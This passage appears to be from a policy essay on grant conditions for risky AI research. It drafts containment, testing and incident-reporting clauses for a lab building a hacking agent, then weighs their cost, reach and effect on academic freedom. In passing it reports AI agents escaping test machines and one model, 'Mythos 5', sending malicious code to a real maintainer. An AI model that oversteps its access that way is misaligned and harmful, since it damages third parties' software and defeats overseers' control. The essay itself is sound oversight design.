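The threshold of two is arbitrary, and the agent may do worse in the test than it could, so a pass should never relax the rules on isolation. The tester should also have the trained model and a draft of the lab's paper. If the paper says the agent can break into almost any system but the agent fails against nine of the ten in the test, something is wrong with the test.

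A good flaw-finding agent will probably break into more than two systems, so the lab can't post it online. The lab can still publish its paper, and the funder could let it lend the agent to software companies that agree not to pass it on.

> 5. If the agent reaches any system outside the test machines, the recipient shall stop the agent at once, tell the funder within 24 hours and send a written account within 14 days.

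If the lab followed the isolation rules and reports an escape on time, the funder should not punish it for the escape. A lab that loses money whenever it reports an accident will report fewer accidents.

> 6. The tester may publish the results. The recipient may ask the tester to remove details that would help an attacker, but may not prevent publication.

In month 14 the lab asks to change the project. Its agents now write good fixes for old software, and the lab wants them to send fixes to real open-source projects over the internet. This would be useful because people use those projects, but it is uncomfortably close to what Mythos 5 did when it sent malicious code to a real maintainer.

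> 7. The recipient shall not give the agent wider access without the funder's written consent. The funder shall answer a request for consent within 30 days and may require any of the precautions listed in the annex. Until the funder answers, the recipient may continue within the existing limits.

The annex could borrow precautions from AISI, which paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own accident. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. For the flaw-finding lab, the funder might allow access to only a short list of websites and require a person to read every fix before the agent sends it. Because the annex lists these precautions from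 the start, the lab can't object that the funder added them partway through the grant.

If the funder doesn't reply, the agents stay offline, which is the opposite of Sahoo and colleagues' default. The delay does the lab little harm, because its original project continues with full funding. The lab also loses nothing by asking, because it can carry on as before if the funder refuses.

> 8. If the recipient prevents a test or sends an incident report late, the funder shall withhold $36,000 from the next payment until the recipient puts this right. The funder shall not pay for any experiment run on an internet-connected machine without the funder's consent. If the recipient releases an agent in breach of clause 4, it shall forfeit or repay $120,000.

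These penalties are small enough for an official to use. They can be small because a lab that skips the tests can't keep the $60,000, so it has less to gain from a breach than a lab that pays for safety out of its general budget. Skipping the tests would still save time, and an impatient researcher may value a month more than $36,000. A university official who signs a false statement about the tests could face much larger penalties under fraud law.

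> 9. The recipient may appeal within 14 days to three people who took no part in the decision, including a specialist in AI security. They shall decide within 30 days. Meanwhile the agent shall remain offline and the funder shall continue to pay salaries.

Without the last sentence, the funder could win most appeals by waiting, because a lab that can't pay its staff for a month will accept almost any terms.

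> 10. The funder shall review the annex every year and publish any changes. A new test applies to later awards, and to this one only if the recipient agrees.

AISI hopes that the good practice it develops with companies will eventually inform formal standards, which the funder could adopt as they appear. Until then, the flaw-finding lab may reach its third year with a test that two years of progress have made far too easy or irrelevant. The funder could reserve the right to replace the test in existing grants, but it would have to specify in the award who chooses the new test, how they choose it and the most it can cost the lab.

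## How much AI research would a condition reach, and at what cost?

A grant condition can bind only people who take grants, and the companies that build the most powerful AI systems mostly don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities made five together, and universities alone made one. Epoch AI, a research group, picks the models by hand, but no plausible change in its selection would put universities ahead of companies. A condition would therefore do little about the models that worry governments most. It could still reach a good deal of other AI research, some of it dangerous. The burden it imposed would depend mainly on how many harmless projects it also covered.

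### Budgets that are hard to compare

Five technology companies planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The White House asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2026 (National Science and Technology Council, 2026, *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*). The companies' upper figure is almost 300 times the White House request.

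That ratio is a poor measure of research spending, because the $828 billion is for data centres, chips and other infrastructure, much of which serves paying customers. The federal money mostly pays for research, and the council counts most of the government's own large computing systems separately, at an estimated $1.9 billion for 2025. Companies don't usually publish what they spend on AI research alone, so nobody can properly compare the two, though companies would surely still be far ahead.

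Bateyko and Levy write that in 2021 a national commission proposed raising non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The $2.8 billion request is less than a tenth of that. George Mason University notes that Congress rejected the cuts the White House had proposed for NSF and NIH, so actual spending may turn out higher than the request.

In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described contributions from more than 15 agencies to a programme that uses AI to speed up science. The $5 billion covers datasets and research facilities as well as grants. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the Energy Department put over $250 million into research awards and that the programme's partners provided over $800 million, which may include contributions in kind, such as $40 million in AI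 tokens and cloud credits from Google. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* says the programme chose 278 projects. If the $250 million covers them all, they average about $900,000 each. Skinner (2026) writes instead that the 278 awards share up to $5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with AIP's breakdown.

Some of the $5 billion the U.S. has pledged for AI in scientific research is probably not new money. The White House science adviser testified that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal funding for science would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

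Still, the programme would be a good place for a safety condition. More than 5,000 applicants competed for the 278 awards, so the funders could have set demanding conditions and still found enough willing researchers. The plans include laboratories where AI directs robots to carry out experiments, and models that predict how living things behave. A condition that applied only to "AI research" might miss both, because their purpose is chemistry or biology.

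A condition tied to the AI budget might not cover even the flaw-finding lab. NITRD, the federal programme that compiles these figures, counts research on AI's own security problems as AI but puts general cybersecurity research in another category. An official could file the lab's grant under either. Stanford HAI uses a broader definition and counts $5.1 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, including $1.9 billion (about 38%) from NSF. NSF's core AI figure for that year is $550 million. A funder that tied its condition to a budget heading could include or exclude hundreds of projects without anyone considering their dangers.

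### What public money still influences

Grants pay for the training of many people whom AI companies hire. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, report that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A student who has spent four years checking that test machines are offline may keep doing so at a company. It is reasonable to hope so, but an employer in a hurry could quickly undo the habit, and nobody seems to have tested whether it lasts.

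Grants also pay for methods and tools that anyone can use. University researchers, partly with NSF money, created SWE-bench, a test of whether AI can fix bugs in real software, and AI companies later advertised their scores on it. Companies share much less. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release their training code. In *Artificial Intelligence*, part of its 2026 budget request, NSF argues for public funding that serves broad interests and not only near-term market forces. But openness also makes a university's mistakes easy to copy. If the flaw-finding lab posts a dangerous agent with full instructions, a criminal may find it more useful than a better agent that a company keeps on its own servers.

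Some companies receive grants too. Innovate UK, part of UKRI, funds business research, and the European Innovation Council gives grants to start-ups. The recipients are mostly small firms, but a small firm can adapt a powerful model that someone else trained, and it may have nobody in charge of security.

### Following the university or the computer

Suppose the flaw-finding lab also receives $300,000 from a software company. If the public funder's condition covers only the project it funds, the lab can use the company's money for reckless experiments. An institution-wide rule like NIH's for engineered DNA would prevent this, if the courts allowed it. But the rule wouldn't cover work done elsewhere, so a professor with a second job at an AI company could run the experiments there.

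Public computing gives funders another means of control. Many universities can't afford the chips that AI research needs, so NSF gives researchers access through the National AI Research Resource. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the resource's new operations centre. NSF is also starting ten regional computing hubs under a $100 million programme, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

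Unlike a grants officer, the staff of a shared computing centre can disconnect an agent's machines from the internet, keep the logs where the lab can't edit them and stop an experiment within minutes. They could also refuse to let the lab copy a trained agent off the system until it has passed a test, which would help prevent the lab from releasing the agent before then.

Access rules would also cover users without a grant. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, gives start-ups and small businesses free time on its machines for AI work. A safety duty in the user agreement could apply to all of these businesses.

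The flaw-finding lab could instead adapt a downloaded model on rented chips, perhaps with cloud credits from a company. If the public centre's rules are too burdensome, researchers with money will go elsewhere, and the centre will mainly supervise those who can't afford to. Researchers may also dislike outsiders reading the logs of their unpublished work. The centre should probably apply the rules only to projects that train or run autonomous agents, and keep what it learns confidential unless something goes wrong.

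### What AI law leaves to funders

Companies can avoid a grant condition by declining the grant, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell AI systems or provide powerful general-purpose models, whether or not they take public money. The Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

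The flaw-finding lab could train its agents and run them offline for three years without the Act applying. If it then sent the agents to repair live software, it could no longer rely on the exemption for testing. But the Act's detailed rules on real-world tests concern "high-risk" systems, and its list of those doesn't obviously include a tool that repairs code. Posting the agent online might also fall outside the Act, because placing something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a university that gives the agent away may not be doing that. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with a very large amount of computation, far more than this lab could afford.

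American lawmakers have also focused on large developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause others.

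Any of these laws would do more about the most powerful models than all the world's research funders acting together. A government that can pass such a law should not treat a grant condition as a substitute. But Congress may not pass one. Hadley wrote in 2022 that most American attempts to make AI audits compulsory had failed because of industry opposition and the expected cost. A law designed for companies with hundreds of lawyers would also be a poor fit for a lab of six people. New York's legislature recognised this when it exempted universities' academic research from the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Such exemptions are sensible, but they leave much of the responsibility for academic AI with universities and their funders.

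### Taking the project elsewhere

Researchers who dislike a condition may look for other money, and AI researchers are more likely than most to find it. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. These professors were unusually well connected, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

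The best evidence on what happens after a funder imposes a condition comes from stem cell research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists who wanted new lines had to find private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared the growth of this research in the US with the growth expected without the policy. American output fell 35% to 40% short of the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners accounted for the recovery.

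Bush's policy denied funding to a whole line of work, whereas a safety condition would only make some work slower and more expensive. The flaw-finding lab would be unlikely to give up $1.2 million to avoid a tester the funder pays for. But the recovery shows which labs can do without public funding. A famous lab with industry contacts, which is also more likely to build something dangerous, could refuse the condition, while a lab at a small state college would have to accept it.

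Funders could make a safety condition harder to avoid by acting together. At least 38 US federal bodies make discretionary grants, according to Bateyko and Levy, and a lab that dislikes NSF's terms could apply to the Energy Department. If the agencies in the Genesis Mission used the same clauses, the lab would gain nothing by switching. Joint action can also influence people who take no grants. After a group of mostly European funders announced in 2018 that papers from their grants must be free to read as soon as they were published, some leading journals changed their rules so that grantees could still publish in them. A shared AI condition might similarly lead cloud companies to sell a standard sealed environment for testing agents.

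Moving to another country's funder is usually harder, because most national grants go to researchers who work in that country. A team could still give the risky part of a project to a partner abroad. American, British and EU funders could require partners to follow the same containment rules, but they could not require this of a lab funded only by China or by a company. Company funding would remain the main way to avoid the condition even if every public funder adopted it.

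A project that leaves public funding isn't always a loss for safety. A large AI company may have better security than a university, and a researcher who moves there may face stricter supervision. The worst outcome is a company gift with no conditions to a university lab with no security staff. A rule covering all research at the university, whoever funds it, would help most in that case.

### Time, money and people

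American researchers already complain about paperwork, with good reason. In surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce this paperwork, lead researchers on federal grants estimated that administration took about 42% of their time on those projects in 2005 and 2012, and 44% in 2018. Researchers who dislike paperwork may have been more likely to respond, and the figures include writing proposals and reports, which would continue whatever the safety rules were. Even so, it is hard to dismiss one more requirement as trivial.

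The amount of work depends heavily on when a funder asks for a safety plan. If each of the 5,000 applicants to the Genesis programme had spent three hours on one, the total would have been 15,000 hours, or about eight working years, and about 94% of that time would have gone into projects that won nothing. Asking only the 278 winners would have taken 834 hours. Stanford's ethics panel saved work in the same way.

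Small institutions pay more per project for the fixed costs of compliance. In 2022 COGR, which represents universities, estimated the first-year cost of new federal rules on disclosing foreign ties and other support. The average ranged from over $100,000 at smaller research institutions to over $400,000 at medium-sized and large ones, though a large university may do ten or twenty times as much research as a small one. COGR has an interest in high estimates, but the pattern makes sense because even a college with three grants must read the rules and train someone. Federal rules also cap how much universities can recover for administration, so the money for a new compliance office may come out of teaching budgets. A funder can avoid that by paying for safety work as a direct cost of the project.

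Even then, precautions are harder to fund from a small grant. The flaw-finding lab can easily fit $60,000 of precautions into its budget, but the same amount would take almost 20% of the median AI-related federal grant, which Stanford HAI puts at $304,000. Labs with small grants need shared facilities. NSF's regional hubs, which NSF describes as partnerships with state and local governments and others, could keep a sealed set of test machines and employ a tester for all nearby colleges.

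Qualified testers may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Hadley argues that a proper AI audit needs a team with knowledge of law, philosophy, statistics and machine learning, among other things, and suggests widening the remit of university review boards, which mostly lack such people. But checking containment, such as whether a machine can reach the internet, doesn't require such a broad team. More people can check a narrow duty like this, which is another reason to prefer it to a general review of a project's ethics.

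Delay can cost a lab more than paperwork does. A lab that waits three months for a tester still has to pay its postdocs, and its agents may be out of date by the time it can run them. NSF may not be ready to take on more work. Kovac reports that members of Congress asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF was holding up.

### Who decides what to study?

Academics object less to the paperwork than to needing an official's permission for an experiment. Governments pay for so much university research that refusing a public grant often means not doing the work, so a condition that requires such permission becomes something close to a licence to do science. The official must decide what is dangerous, and people's views of AI's dangers depend partly on their politics. Even if officials refused few experiments, cautious researchers would avoid suspect topics. Some of the most useful work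 could suffer first, including work that companies would rather not see done. To prove that a company's popular agent can empty its users' bank accounts, for example, a team has to build the attack.

Some evidence for this kind of self-censorship comes from NIH-funded research. In 2003 members of Congress questioned NIH grants for research on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use, and NIH defended the grants. Kempner (2008) surveyed 82 of the researchers for *The Chilling Effect*. About half said they now removed controversial words from their proposals, and a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. The survey had no comparison group and may have attracted the most aggrieved researchers, but many of those surveyed changed their behaviour even though they had kept their funding.

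The usual reply is that a safety duty can govern how people do research while leaving them free to choose what they study. For example, a chemist may study any explosive, but not in a student dormitory. Under the containment clause, the flaw-finding lab may investigate any question about its agents and publish the answers, provided that it runs them offline. An official who dislikes the project has no extra power over it, because the inspector checks only the machines.

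This reply is convincing for containment, logs and incident reports, but weaker when the research question depends on the method. Researchers can't fully learn how agents behave on the open internet by watching them offline, so a funder can prevent that study by refusing access. A limit on releasing agents also stops other scientists from repeating the work exactly. Both clauses restrict academic freedom, much as the rules on human subjects do, and a funder should defend them as restrictions worth having. Clear grounds for refusal and an independent appeal would reduce the harm. But if political appointees can cancel grants at will, researchers have good reason to doubt that the conditions will always be used for safety.

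### Leaving harmless work alone

Most AI research needs no special precautions. A team that predicts crop yields from satellite images, for example, gains nothing from a sealed network. Exempting such work would answer much of the objection about cost and some of the objection about freedom, since most researchers would never deal with a safety official.

Stanford HAI counts 22,364 AI-related federal grants from 2013 to 2024, or about 1,900 a year. If every grant needed $60,000 of precautions, each year's awards would cost about $112 million extra. If one in twenty met the trigger, the extra cost would be under $6 million. One in twenty is only an illustration, because nobody has counted how many projects would meet the trigger. The actual share is probably rising as more labs build agents. At one in five, the extra cost would be about $22 million, which agencies could afford, since they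 made $5.1 billion in AI-related grants in 2024.

Researchers have a strong incentive to claim an exemption. The flaw-finding lab might truthfully describe its agent as "a tool for software maintenance", and asking applicants whether their work is "low-risk" would invite that sort of answer. It is much better to ask whether they will train or modify an agent that can run commands without a person's approval, because a false "no" is easier to prove. The funder could then compare the answers from a random sample of exempt projects with the papers those projects produce.

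An exemption should also end when the project changes. The crop team might decide in its second year to train an agent to run a greenhouse, controlling the pumps, heating and chemical store. The team's original answer was honest but would no longer describe the work, so the team should have to tell the funder before switching the agent on.
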